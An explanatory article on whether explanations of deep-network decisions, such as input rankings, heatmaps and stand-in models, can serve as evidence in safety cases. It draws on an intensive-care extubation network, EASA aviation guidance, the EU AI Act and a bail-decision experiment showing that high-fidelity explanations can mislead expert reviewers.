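# Using explanations of deep-network decisions in safety assessment

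## Safety assessment, deep networks and explanations

A safety assessment examines a system to judge whether it is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Assessors and regulators have long made such judgements about aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and medical devices. Some of the systems they now assess contain a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these parameters until the network's outputs fit a set of example data. Engineers do not write the parameters, and no one can tell from reading them why the network gave a particular output.

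Developers therefore often supply explanations along with the network. In this field, an explanation is any output meant to show a person why a network gave a result or how it behaves in general, such as a picture with the influential regions coloured in, a ranking of input features, a few similar past cases, or a paragraph of reasons. The ISO/IEC (2025) technical specification on explainability defines a system as explainable to a given audience if that audience can grasp the reasons for its behaviour. A chart that is clear to the engineer who made it may therefore be unclear to a doctor, and even a chart that both understand may not establish whether the system is safe.

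### The safety case

In intensive care, for example, a patient who cannot breathe unaided depends on a mechanical ventilator, which pushes air through a tube in the windpipe. Clinicians must eventually remove the tube (extubation), the last step in weaning the patient from the machine. If they remove it too early, they may have to reinsert it, sometimes urgently. If they wait too long, the patient suffers needless discomfort and remains at risk of complications such as pneumonia.

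Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, trained a deep network on intensive-care records to predict whether a patient will be ready for extubation in the next hour. Its 25 inputs include age, heart rate, ventilator settings and a sedation score. No hospital had used this research model, but other groups are building similar ones, and the review *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* presents them as an aid to clinical judgement.

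Safety engineers begin by identifying hazards, undesirable situations that put life at risk. They estimate the risk of each hazard, typically from the likelihood and severity of harm, and write a safety requirement to reduce any risk that is too high. For the weaning network, Jia and colleagues require the prediction of readiness to be timely. An assessor would want the requirement to specify how many hours early counts as untimely, and for which patients.

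The developer answers the assessor with a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines this as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one application in one operating environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true or false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result or a simulation. The argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim.

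In the weaning example, the top claim is that the network meets the requirement on timing. Jia and colleagues break it into smaller claims that follow the stages of development: the data were suitable, the algorithm was chosen by weighing performance against explainability, the training complied with the requirement, and the final checks show that the network meets it. They divide these further until a piece of evidence can support each claim directly. One such claim is that the predictions rest on valid clinical factors. The evidence for it is a ranking of the inputs by their importance to the network, which the team compared with published weaning practice and discussed with clinicians. The argument is roughly that if the ranking is right about the network, and clinicians would also weigh the top inputs, then the network has learned a real clinical relationship. Clinicians could judge from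 their own knowledge whether the inputs were sensible, but they could not tell by looking at the ranking whether it was right about the network.

Engineers usually draw such a structure as a tree. The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes the most common set of symbols for showing how evidence supports a top-level claim through increasingly detailed steps. Drawing the tree makes gaps visible, and Jia and colleagues mark several branches of theirs as unfinished. They warn that its evidence would not justify using the network on patients, which would often require clinical trials as well.

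The wording of the top claim matters as much as the argument supporting it. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) takes the claim that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use" and specifies which pump is meant, what use counts as routine and how far the risks must fall to be adequate. A safety case for the weaning network would likewise have to specify the version of the model, the kind of patient and the kind of ward. A safety claim holds only for a particular system in a particular context, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

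Safety cases grew out of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. They have not always worked. After Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's report found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and amounted to a paperwork exercise. Hawkins, drawing on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, puts part of the blame on confirmation bias, in which people who presume a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Such people can very easily find a sensible-looking explanation to use as evidence.

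### Why a deep network is hard to assess

Engineers of conventional safety-critical software write a specification of what the program must do, then design and code the program and test it against the specification. The assessor can judge the program against the same document. Paterson and colleagues explain that, for a network, representative data sets take the place of a detailed specification. Here the data are records of past patients and what happened to them, and no document states whether the tube should come out for each combination of 25 readings.

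Developers often fall back on human performance as the standard, but it is unreliable. Clinicians differ from one another, each varies over time, and they may disagree about the best treatment for a given patient, as Jia and colleagues note. Test scores help, but they are averages over the patients in the test data, and networks with similar averages can behave differently. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, compared two weaning networks of nearly equal accuracy and found that they gave weight to different inputs.

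An assessor who inspects a deep network directly may still not understand its decisions. ISO/IEC remark in a draft specification that millions of parameters do not usually amount to an intelligible account of a decision process. McDermid and colleagues add that the network's internal structure may not match the features a person would use for the same decision, which would make it hard to interpret even under inspection. Some image networks misclassify an object when someone adds noise too faint for a human to notice. Simpler models, such as short decision trees, avoid much of this difficulty because a person can follow the branches, but they too become impossible to follow with enough inputs.

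Larger and more general systems raise further problems. Lee and colleagues observe that developers of generative models discover what their systems can do only after training, and that an application may depend on a model that another company can update without notice. An assessor cannot assume that such an application will stay the same after approval.

Where no one has written down the correct behaviour, explanations at least let an expert compare what the network appears to rely on with what it ought to rely on. This comparison may reveal a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. The expert still has to judge what the network ought to rely on. McDermid and colleagues point out that explanation methods describe a model's behaviour but do not justify it. If a chart shows that the sedation score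 carried great weight, for example, a clinician has to decide whether it should have.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the network's rating of this patient, at this hour, as not ready. A global explanation describes the network's behaviour as a whole, for example which inputs matter most across all patients. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop on the subject in March 2025. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, participants thought global explanations were more useful to regulators and local ones more relevant to clinicians.

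They also differ in form. Most of what reaches a reviewer (anyone who uses an explanation to judge the system) belongs to one of six families:

- An *attribution* is a score for how much each input feature or image region contributed to an output. On an image, developers draw the scores as a heatmap. For the weaning network they would draw a bar chart, with one bar for each reading.
- A *stand-in model* is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, that developers fit to the network's outputs, either around a single case or overall. Its *fidelity* is how often it gives the same output as the network.
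- An *example-based explanation* consists of cases: past patients similar to this one, patients typical of a group, or training cases that strongly influenced the result.
- A *counterfactual* is a changed version of an input, as close to the original as possible, that gets a different output. For a patient whom the network rates as not ready, it might be the same patient with a lower airway pressure and a successful trial of breathing unaided.
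- A *concept explanation* estimates how much an idea that people have defined in advance, such as "fluid on the lung" in a chest X-ray, mattered to the output.
- A *written reason* is a sentence or longer text that gives grounds for the output in ordinary language. The system itself may produce it, or a separate text generator may.

Explanations of the same form can be local or global. A set of attributions for one patient is a local explanation, and the average of such attributions over thousands of patients is a global one.

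### Faithful and plausible explanations

ISO/IEC's draft definition of an explanation covers both rationales and justifications. A rationale identifies what actually affected the system's decision. A justification gives sufficient grounds for the decision, whether or not the system used them, so a doctor who has never seen the network could write a good justification for leaving the tube in.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw a related distinction in terms that many researchers use. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network actually computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. They illustrate the difference with an invented case in which a program processes texts and a heatmap marks the words on which each answer supposedly depended. The marks have nothing to do with how the program reached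 its answers. They fall on random content words when the answer is correct and on random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, trust those answers more, and so do better at their task, even though the explanations are not faithful.

The case is deliberately extreme, but ordinary reviews have the same problem. Asking experts whether an explanation makes sense measures only its plausibility. If they could tell whether it was faithful, they would already understand the network and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by people who see the explanations do not establish faithfulness either. A hospital that only wants better decisions might accept this, but an assessor who treats the heatmap as a fact about the network needs it to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example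 when a judge relies on it to weigh a prediction of reoffending.

Written explanations from language models need particular care. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive, unfaithful text can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations. Faithfulness is hard to test for any type of explanation because no one can observe the decision process directly. Researchers use proxies instead, and their conclusions can vary from one task or model to another. High fidelity does not establish faithfulness, since a stand-in model may match the network's outputs through a different process.

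Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies and so leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that researchers ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or range of inputs.

### Who uses an explanation, and for what decision

McDermid and colleagues list many people who may want an explanation, including insurers and the courts. A safety assessment mainly involves the following roles, and one person or organisation may hold more than one.

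| Role | In the weaning example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trains the network | Which data and model to use, and when the network is ready for assessment |
| Safety engineer | The specialist who analyses its hazards | Which claims the safety case must make, and what evidence each one needs |
| Domain expert | An intensive-care clinician | Before use, whether the factors behind the predictions make clinical sense; in use, whether to act on a prediction for a given patient |
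| Assessor | An examiner independent of the developer | Whether the evidence and argument support the claims |
| Regulator | The MHRA in Britain | Whether to approve the product |
| Operator | The hospital | Whether to use the network on its own wards, and with what precautions |

Patients are not in the table because they seldom judge the system, though its predictions affect them most directly. Accident investigators become involved later, if something has gone wrong.

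England's health service, for example, divides safety duties between developer and operator. The DCB0129 standard requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to manage clinical risks, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The companion standard, DCB0160, covers the organisation that deploys the system. The manufacturer must share its safety case report, and the hospital must then assess how it will use the system and what local risks arise, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. The hospital cannot rely on the manufacturer's conclusion alone, because its patients may be older or sicker than those in the training data and its staff may use the predictions differently.

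The current versions of both standards date from 2018, and NHS England is reviewing them partly because they do not adequately address AI. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) made recommendations to government in September, and the official response is still to come. According to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026), the recommendations include a staged rollout of new tools and continuous monitoring. Under such a scheme, approval would become a series of decisions, and regulators and hospitals would have to re-examine the evidence, including explanations, while the network was already advising on patients.

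## Deciding who will read the explanation and what safety question it must answer

Before anyone computes a heatmap or a ranking, the developer and the safety engineer should write down who will read the explanation, what decision that person has to make, what safety question bears on it, and what answer would change the decision. A developer who picks the explanation method first can easily end up with a chart that is not relevant to any reader's question.

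For the weaning network, such a note might name an intensive-care consultant as the reader. The consultant must decide whether to accept the claim that the predictions are based on valid clinical factors. The safety question is whether the network depends heavily on any input that is irrelevant to a patient's readiness to breathe unaided. The consultant will reject the claim if such an input ranks among the ten most important of the network's 25 inputs.

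The last part of the note is easy to leave out, but showing the consultant a ranking can help the assessment only if some possible ranking would lead the consultant to reject the claim. Deciding in advance which rankings would do that also makes it harder to invent a plausible explanation for whatever chart comes out.

Explanations cannot answer some safety questions. Finding out how often the network rates patients as ready too soon, for example, requires test results. Regulators can avoid seeking the wrong kind of evidence by asking early about the decision the system will inform. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that aviation authorities ask an applicant what decision or action a system may influence and what it should not be used for. It advises them to get a description of the system's function, its limits and the human's role before they discuss routes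 to approval in detail.

### Matching the explanation to the reader

McDermid and colleagues sort people's reasons for wanting an explanation into six purposes. Everyone wants *clarity*. *Compliance* matters to those who must show or check that a system meets the law or good practice. *Confidence* matters to people deciding how far to rely on a prediction before acting on it. *Consent and control* matters to people such as a driver who has to understand why a car is returning control. People affected by a prediction may want to *challenge* it, and developers and investigators use explanations for *continual improvement*.

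The purpose largely determines whether the explanation should be local or global, and when the reader needs it. A regulator needs a global explanation before anyone uses the system, a clinician needs a local one at the time of the prediction, and an accident investigator needs both after the accident. McDermid and colleagues suggest methods for each reader. For example, counterfactuals may suit a clinician, who often has information that the network lacks, such as a biopsy result, and may therefore expect a different prediction.

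For the weaning network, this approach leads to something like the following.

| Reader | Safety question | Suitable explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the network learned a shortcut from the hospital records? | Global attributions, and the training cases with most influence on its errors | Retrain the network or send it for assessment |
| Safety engineer | What do the patients whom it rates as ready too early have in common? | Local attributions for those errors, compared across patients | Add a safety requirement or restrict the use |
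| Clinician reviewing the network before use | Does it rely on inputs that make clinical sense? | Global attributions | Accept or reject the claim about clinical factors |
| Clinician at the bedside | Does this prediction depend on a reading that looks wrong or out of date? | A local attribution or counterfactual, shown with the prediction | Act on the prediction, wait or examine the patient again |
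| Assessor or regulator | Does the network rely on the same factors in every patient group that the approval would cover? | Global attributions for each group, with evidence that they are faithful | Approve, restrict or refuse |
| Accident investigator | Why did the network rate this patient as ready, and would it do the same for others? | A local explanation of the recorded case, then a global one | Recommend a correction or withdrawal |

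McDermid and colleagues drew their six purposes from their own work with developers, industry and regulators. They did not survey readers, and they call for studies to test the categories. Their table of methods is meant as an illustration, but it seems too narrow for safety work because it assigns no local explanations to a regulator approving a system. An assessor who learns of ten dangerous errors in testing will probably want to look at each of them.

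Two readers can also interpret the same chart differently, as the comparison of the two weaning networks shows. One was a convolutional network, a design best known for image recognition. Its attributions for age, gender and ethnicity were close to zero, while the other network gave more weight to age and gender. The convolutional network also gave more weight to two factors that clinicians would normally consider, the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode of operation.

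A clinician can use these charts to judge fairly directly whether the factors make sense, but a regulator can't use them to establish whether the network treats men and women equally well. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the convolutional network is less biased, because a model that ignores gender can still be biased and may even be more so. The charts do give the regulator a reason to ask for other evidence, such as error rates by age and sex.

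### EASA's objectives for developers, assessors and investigators

EASA has worked out in more detail than most regulators what explanation each reader needs. Its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) is non-binding guidance that gives companies early notice of what EASA may expect from them. The paper covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work with a person as a team (Level 2), and it sets numbered objectives for the applicant, the company that seeks approval.

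EASA separates two kinds of explainability by audience. *Development and post-operations explainability* gives engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators the insight they need into the design. *Operational explainability* gives users, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, the understandable information they need on how the system reached a result.

EASA gives a system that recommends an alternative airport when a flight cannot land at its destination as an example of Level 1 assistance. Suppose a developer has trained a deep network for such a system on records of past diversions.

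Under objective EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than the end users who needs an explanation at any stage of the system's life. The list must state each person's role, responsibilities and expected expertise, including any assumptions about training. For the diversion assistant, it would include at least the design engineers, the certification specialists and the accident investigators. The entry on expertise can show that an explanation will not work. If the applicant assumes that an investigator can interpret attributions, someone must train the investigator to do so.

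Under EXP-02, the applicant should characterise what each of these readers needs. EASA expects the explanations to support at least three broad goals, and an applicant would have to turn each into a question that could have an unfavourable answer.

*Strengthening the input-output link* means showing more clearly how the inputs lead to the output. A certification specialist might ask whether the recommendation depends on weather, fuel and runway length, or mostly on where the airline's flights have diverted in the past. The airline's past pattern could predict the recorded choices well and still be a poor guide in an emergency.

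*Detection of residual bias* concerns bias that remains in the trained model after the developer has dealt with the data. The records may contain few diversions to small airports, so the network may rank those airports too low even when one of them is the safest choice.

*Absence of unintended behaviours* is the hardest goal to support with explanations, because they are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. An explanation may reveal that the network favours a closed airport when the opening-hours field is empty. But a hundred explanations that show nothing odd do not establish that the network has no such fault, since the next flight may combine inputs in a way that nobody examined.

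EXP-03 then requires the applicant to identify and document the methods that meet these needs. The methods may explain the whole model (global) or one output (local). EASA's examples come mainly from image networks and include images that most strongly activate a part of the network and heatmaps for single outputs. EASA calls the examples illustrative and expects them to change with research. An applicant who copies a method from the list without going through EXP-01 and EXP-02 would be choosing it without first establishing the needs it must meet.

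EASA also considers explainability impractical without *learning assurance*, which is evidence that the developer has managed the data and training properly and that the model performs as intended. A clear explanation of why the diversion assistant chose an airport is of little use if nobody knows how often it chooses well.

Several other objectives cover information that many researchers would not call an explanation. The system should indicate its confidence in an output (EXP-04), monitor whether its inputs lie within the conditions its developer designed it for (EXP-05), and let investigators retrieve a record of its operation (EXP-09). A warning that the weather is outside the design conditions may give a pilot a better reason to ignore the system's recommendation than any list of influential inputs could.

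### What an operator needs from an explanation

How much explanation operators need depends on how much the system changes their work. At Level 1A, where a system only enhances what a person perceives, EASA sees no need for explanations beyond what existing rules on interface design require. From Level 1B upward, where a system supports decisions, the operator needs enough explanation to judge its suggestions. A fully autonomous system has no operator to inform, but EASA still expects developers, authorities and investigators to need explanations.

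EASA lists five attributes of an explanation for an operator: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. An explanation is *understandable* if it is clear and unambiguous to the operator in the context of the task. It is *relevant* if the operator can use it to assess whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. For the diversion assistant, relevant information might include the source of the weather data and whether the network traded a margin of safety against cost. The network's internal workings would not help the pilot choose an airport.

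*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes explanations built around something controllers already consider, which is how other aircraft limit what a given aircraft can safely do. Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. In simulated exercises, controllers watched two computer agents direct traffic and commented aloud while a display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant. One agent followed rules and the other optimised plans for many aircraft together. Neither was a deep network, but choosing what to show is much the same problem for deep networks.

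The controllers could use the display to find faults. They noticed that the rule-based agent treated one aircraft as relevant because another, only 12 knots faster, was catching up with it, and concluded that the agent was too cautious. The optimising agent also displayed complete flight plans, which the controllers saw as a benefit but found harder to interpret. The findings are preliminary and consist of comments, so they do not establish how often a controller would catch a dangerous mistake. They do suggest that experts can criticise a system more easily when the explanation uses concepts from their own work.

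*Level of abstraction* means the amount of detail. A novice may need more than an expert, and anyone short of time needs less. EASA adds that users who trust the system may accept fewer details, while those with little trust may ask for more. Giving more detail to users with little trust seems sound, but giving less to those who already trust the system is riskier, because they are the most likely to accept its errors and less detail gives them fewer chances to notice one.

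*Timeliness* depends on the action. If a system can lower the landing gear, EASA would want it to tell the crew first, because the change affects how the aircraft flies. In a very urgent situation, an explanation may be useful only afterwards. Pilots can also learn in training how the system generally works and use that knowledge in flight, which EASA calls latent explainability.

Under Objective EXP-17, the applicant should ensure that the explanation of each output relevant to the task is valid. EASA offers no means of compliance for *validity*, the attribute closest to faithfulness, although it gives detailed advice on the other four. A display could therefore be clear, relevant, concise and prompt while giving the pilot a false account of the network, and the paper gives the applicant no agreed way to detect this.

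### From guidance to aviation rules

EASA has since begun to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it says proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes the main change as a new framework that applies to all aviation sectors.

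The proposal appears to change the legal status of the ideas on explainability more than their content. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, give Issue 02 of the concept paper as the basis for the work. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary for drone operators, describes a draft provision on human-centred design, DS.AI.170, that would require operational explainability. According to this summary, the draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If EASA adopts the proposal, applicants would have to provide explanations for operators.

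The consultation ran until February 2026. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to link the general framework to existing rules, such as those on aircraft certification. The second notice was not among the recent AI publications that EASA listed for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026.

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial essay on the opening chapters, the draft still separates operational from development explainability.

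### The AI Act and medical devices

Article 13 of the AI Act, on transparency, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations deploying them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. The Act's high-risk category includes AI used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, as well as in many regulated products. The instructions for use must cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

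Article 13 is mainly about one reader, the deploying organisation, which for the weaning network would be the hospital. An assessor would instead consult the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. Article 13 also leaves the developer considerable freedom, because it includes the words "where applicable" and does not prescribe a heatmap, a ranking or any other form.

The duty does not yet apply. The EU postponed it through an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and high-risk systems embedded in products must comply from 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). Those products include medical devices, according to National Law Review, so a developer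 who wanted to sell the weaning network in the EU as a high-risk medical device would have until August 2028. Aviation follows a separate route: Article 108 brings the Act's requirements into aviation law, and EASA writes the detailed rules.

In 2024 three medical regulators, the MHRA, the US Food and Drug Administration and Health Canada, jointly published non-binding guidance called *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices: Guiding Principles*. They organise their advice around who needs information, why, what, where, when and how, much as EASA starts from the audience and its needs. Their audiences are wider than Article 13's and include patients as well as the professionals who use a device. They also want manufacturers to communicate known biases, failure modes and gaps in the data.

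The three regulators ask for less explanation than EASA does. They treat a device's logic (how it reached a result) as information to share when available, whereas EASA expects explanations for operators from Level 1B upwards. A manufacturer could follow the medical principles, and probably satisfy Article 13 too, without producing an attribution. The weaning network's developer needs the ranking of inputs because of a claim in the safety case, whatever these rules require.

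## What makes an explanation evidence and not just reassurance

An explanation supports a safety claim only if it would probably have looked different had the claim been false. In the weaning network's safety case, the evidence for the claim that the predictions rest on valid clinical factors is a ranking of the inputs. An intensive-care consultant might find this ranking sensible, but that supports the claim only if the ranking would probably have looked different had the network relied on something irrelevant.

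If a faulty network would have produced an equally sensible ranking, the consultant's approval gives the assessor no evidence of whether the network is faulty, though the consultant may still feel more confident. Assurance is justified confidence that the system is safe for its intended use, whereas reassurance is a rise in confidence that would have occurred whether or not the system was safe. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues describe a similar effect, "ersatz understanding", in which people who read a rationale produced after the fact wrongly believe they understand the model better.

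### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An assessor receives a network that reads chest X-rays, along with heatmaps of the image regions that influenced its outputs. Experience with similar networks suggests that four in five are sound and one in five relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's mark on the image. The odds that this network is sound are therefore 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A panel of radiologists then reviews the heatmaps and approves them.

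To weigh the panel's approval as evidence, the assessor needs to know how often the panel approves heatmaps from sound networks and how often it approves heatmaps from networks that use a shortcut. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. The assessor multiplies the earlier odds that the network is sound by this ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose a network has an 80% chance of being sound, or odds of 4 to 1. Panel A approves the heatmaps of 90% of sound networks and 80% of shortcut-using ones, so its approval multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125. The new odds are 4.5 to 1, and the probability that the network is sound rises to about 82%. Panel B also approves 90% of sound networks but only 10% of shortcut-using ones, so its approval multiplies the original odds by 9. The new odds are 36 to 1, and the probability rises to about 97%.

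| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Approves sound networks | 90% | 90% |
| Approves shortcut-using networks | 80% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 1.125 | 9 |
| Probability of a sound network before the review | 80% | 80% |
| After an approval | 82% | 97% |
| After a rejection | 67% | 31% |

An assessor who wanted to be 95% sure could rely on panel B's approval but would learn almost nothing from panel A's. Yet the two panels might write identical reports on a sound network, and panel A's radiologists might feel just as certain as panel B's. The panels differ only in how they respond to faulty networks, so the developer has to find out how often reviewers miss deliberately planted faults.

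The ratio also applies to only one kind of fault. Panel B is good at noticing shortcuts, but its approval might be no evidence against another fault, such as a network that performs badly on small children's X-rays because its training data included few of them. A safety case therefore has to specify which fault the explanation would have revealed.

The developer also can't multiply the ratio by showing more heatmaps. If a method fails to reveal the shortcut in one image, it will probably fail to reveal it in the next, so twenty approved heatmaps from one method may be little stronger evidence than one.

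### What an explanation needs in order to count as evidence

Anything that makes reviewers respond the same way to sound and faulty networks moves the ratio towards 1. An explanation can fail this way for several reasons, and each suggests a practical condition.

The most basic condition is that the explanation be faithful to what the network computes. If a heatmap does not depend on that computation, a shortcut cannot change it, and the ratio is exactly 1 no matter how expert the panel is. Partial failure also weakens the evidence. Suppose the heatmap method works for only half of the shortcut-using networks, and for the other half draws a plausible picture that panel B approves 90% of the time. The panel now approves half of all shortcut-using networks instead of a tenth, so the ratio falls from 9 to 1.8, and an approval raises the probability only to 88%.

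A faithful explanation may still be too vague to be wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a method gave almost the same explanation for why a picture of a dog might be labelled "husky" and why it might be labelled "flute". Reviewers who saw only the first explanation might have found it convincing, but an explanation that fits both labels is poor evidence for either.

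Heatmaps are especially prone to this problem because they show where in an image the network responded but not what it responded to. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that when a heatmap highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the network has recognised a kidney or responded to something else in the same place. Inputs from health records have a clearer meaning. A high score for blood glucose at least identifies the quantity, so a clinician can disagree with it. This gives the weaning network's developer an advantage over the developer of an X-ray network.

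The explanation must also cover the cases in which the hazard arises. For the weaning network, these include the patients it rates as ready too early. A ranking averaged over all patients could easily miss a fault confined to a few of them. If an irrelevant input carried half the weight for 2% of patients and none for the rest, its share averaged over all patients would be 1%. With 25 inputs, the average share per input is 4%, so this input would sit near the bottom of the ranking and the consultant would have no reason to object. A separate ranking for those patients would put it at the top.

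The reviewer also has to be able to understand the explanation. A pathologist who works with established criteria for tissue samples may not know how to interpret a map of scores, and Afroogh and colleagues describe how people in this position fall back on their own assumptions. They tend to suppose that the network used the same evidence they would have used. Such a reviewer would approve a faulty network's map for the same reason as a sound network's.

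Finally, the explanation has to be tied to a decision, as in the note that lists in advance which rankings would lead the consultant to reject the claim. Without such a note, the approval rate may approach 100% for both sound and faulty networks.

An explanation that meets one of these conditions may fail the others. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* distinguishes physiological plausibility, faithfulness, user comprehension and patient benefit, and argues that showing one of them should prompt evaluation of the others, not replace it. It recommends comparing how people perform with and without explanations of the same AI predictions, and counting the errors they detect as well as asking for their opinions.

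### Why high fidelity is not enough

Developers who explain a network with a stand-in model usually report its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the network's. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) proved in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead, so a figure such as 98% does not prove that the explanation is right.

The proof uses two inputs that always have the same value. The model ignores the first input and gives a positive output whenever the second is zero or more. The stand-in applies the same rule to the first input and ignores the second. Because the inputs are always equal, the stand-in's output always matches the model's, and fidelity is 100%. But if people consider the first input proper and the second improper, they will approve a model that uses only the improper one.

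Suppose a hospital puts every patient who is nearly ready for extubation in bay 4 and switches those patients, and no others, to a particular ventilator mode. A network trained on the records might learn to rely on the bay number, while the stand-in model used to explain it relies on the ventilator mode. The two would agree on every patient in the records, and a clinician would find the stand-in reasonable. If the hospital then rearranged its bays, their outputs would diverge, and the network would begin to give bad advice.

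The correlation does not have to be perfect. Lakkaraju and Bastani also derived a limit on how much fidelity a stand-in must lose when it leaves out the improper inputs. Suppose the best stand-in of any kind disagrees with the network on 2% of cases, and a model that cannot use the improper inputs disagrees with it on only 1%. If that restricted model is no harder to summarise without the improper inputs, some acceptable-looking stand-in disagrees with the network on at most 2% + 2 × 1% = 4% of cases. Its fidelity would be at least 96%, and few reviewers would see the drop from 98% as a warning.

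Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations mislead people with relevant knowledge. They recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 said they knew in depth how bail is decided and 31 had at least some familiarity with the process. The data described about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail, with 37 features for each defendant. The students first said which features a model should and should not use. Race and gender topped the list of features to exclude, while previous time in jail and previous failure to appear in court topped the list to include.

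The researchers built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students most wanted. Because the model was a readable set of rules, not a deep network, they could show it to some participants and find out what people thought of it when they knew how it worked. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three stand-ins, chosen at random, and then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

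| What the participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules, which use race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| A stand-in with race, gender and the two desired features | 98.9% | 10% |
| A stand-in with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| A stand-in with the two desired features but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Participants who saw the last of these stand-ins were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw its real rules. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, but this evidently did not help much. In their written reasons, participants mostly cited whether race and gender appeared.

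Each group had about ten people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and the participants were students, not judges. The researchers also set out to mislead them. But a developer could get the same result unintentionally by trying several stand-ins of similar fidelity and keeping the one the experts liked best.

The experiment did not include an acceptable model, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from it, but it does suggest an upper limit. Even if every participant had approved the explanation of an acceptable model, the ratio for the most misleading stand-in would have been only 100 / 88, or about 1.14. With the invented starting odds of 4 to 1, approval would raise the probability that the model is acceptable from 80% to 82%, about as much as panel A's approval would.

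As a remedy, Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining students explore different explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but a reviewer who can ask about a suspect input is harder to mislead than one who sees a single finished chart.

### The case for testing instead of explaining

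If explanations mislead so easily, assessors might do better to ignore them and test the network. According to Cinà and colleagues' summary, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in a 2021 paper on the "false hope" of explainable AI in health care that explanations may be useful for describing a model in general but not for judging an individual case. Users often cannot tell whether the explanation of one prediction is sensible and fall back on intuition. In a 2020 talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, however, Ghassemi said that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, and recommended explanations for auditing systems for flaws and bias.

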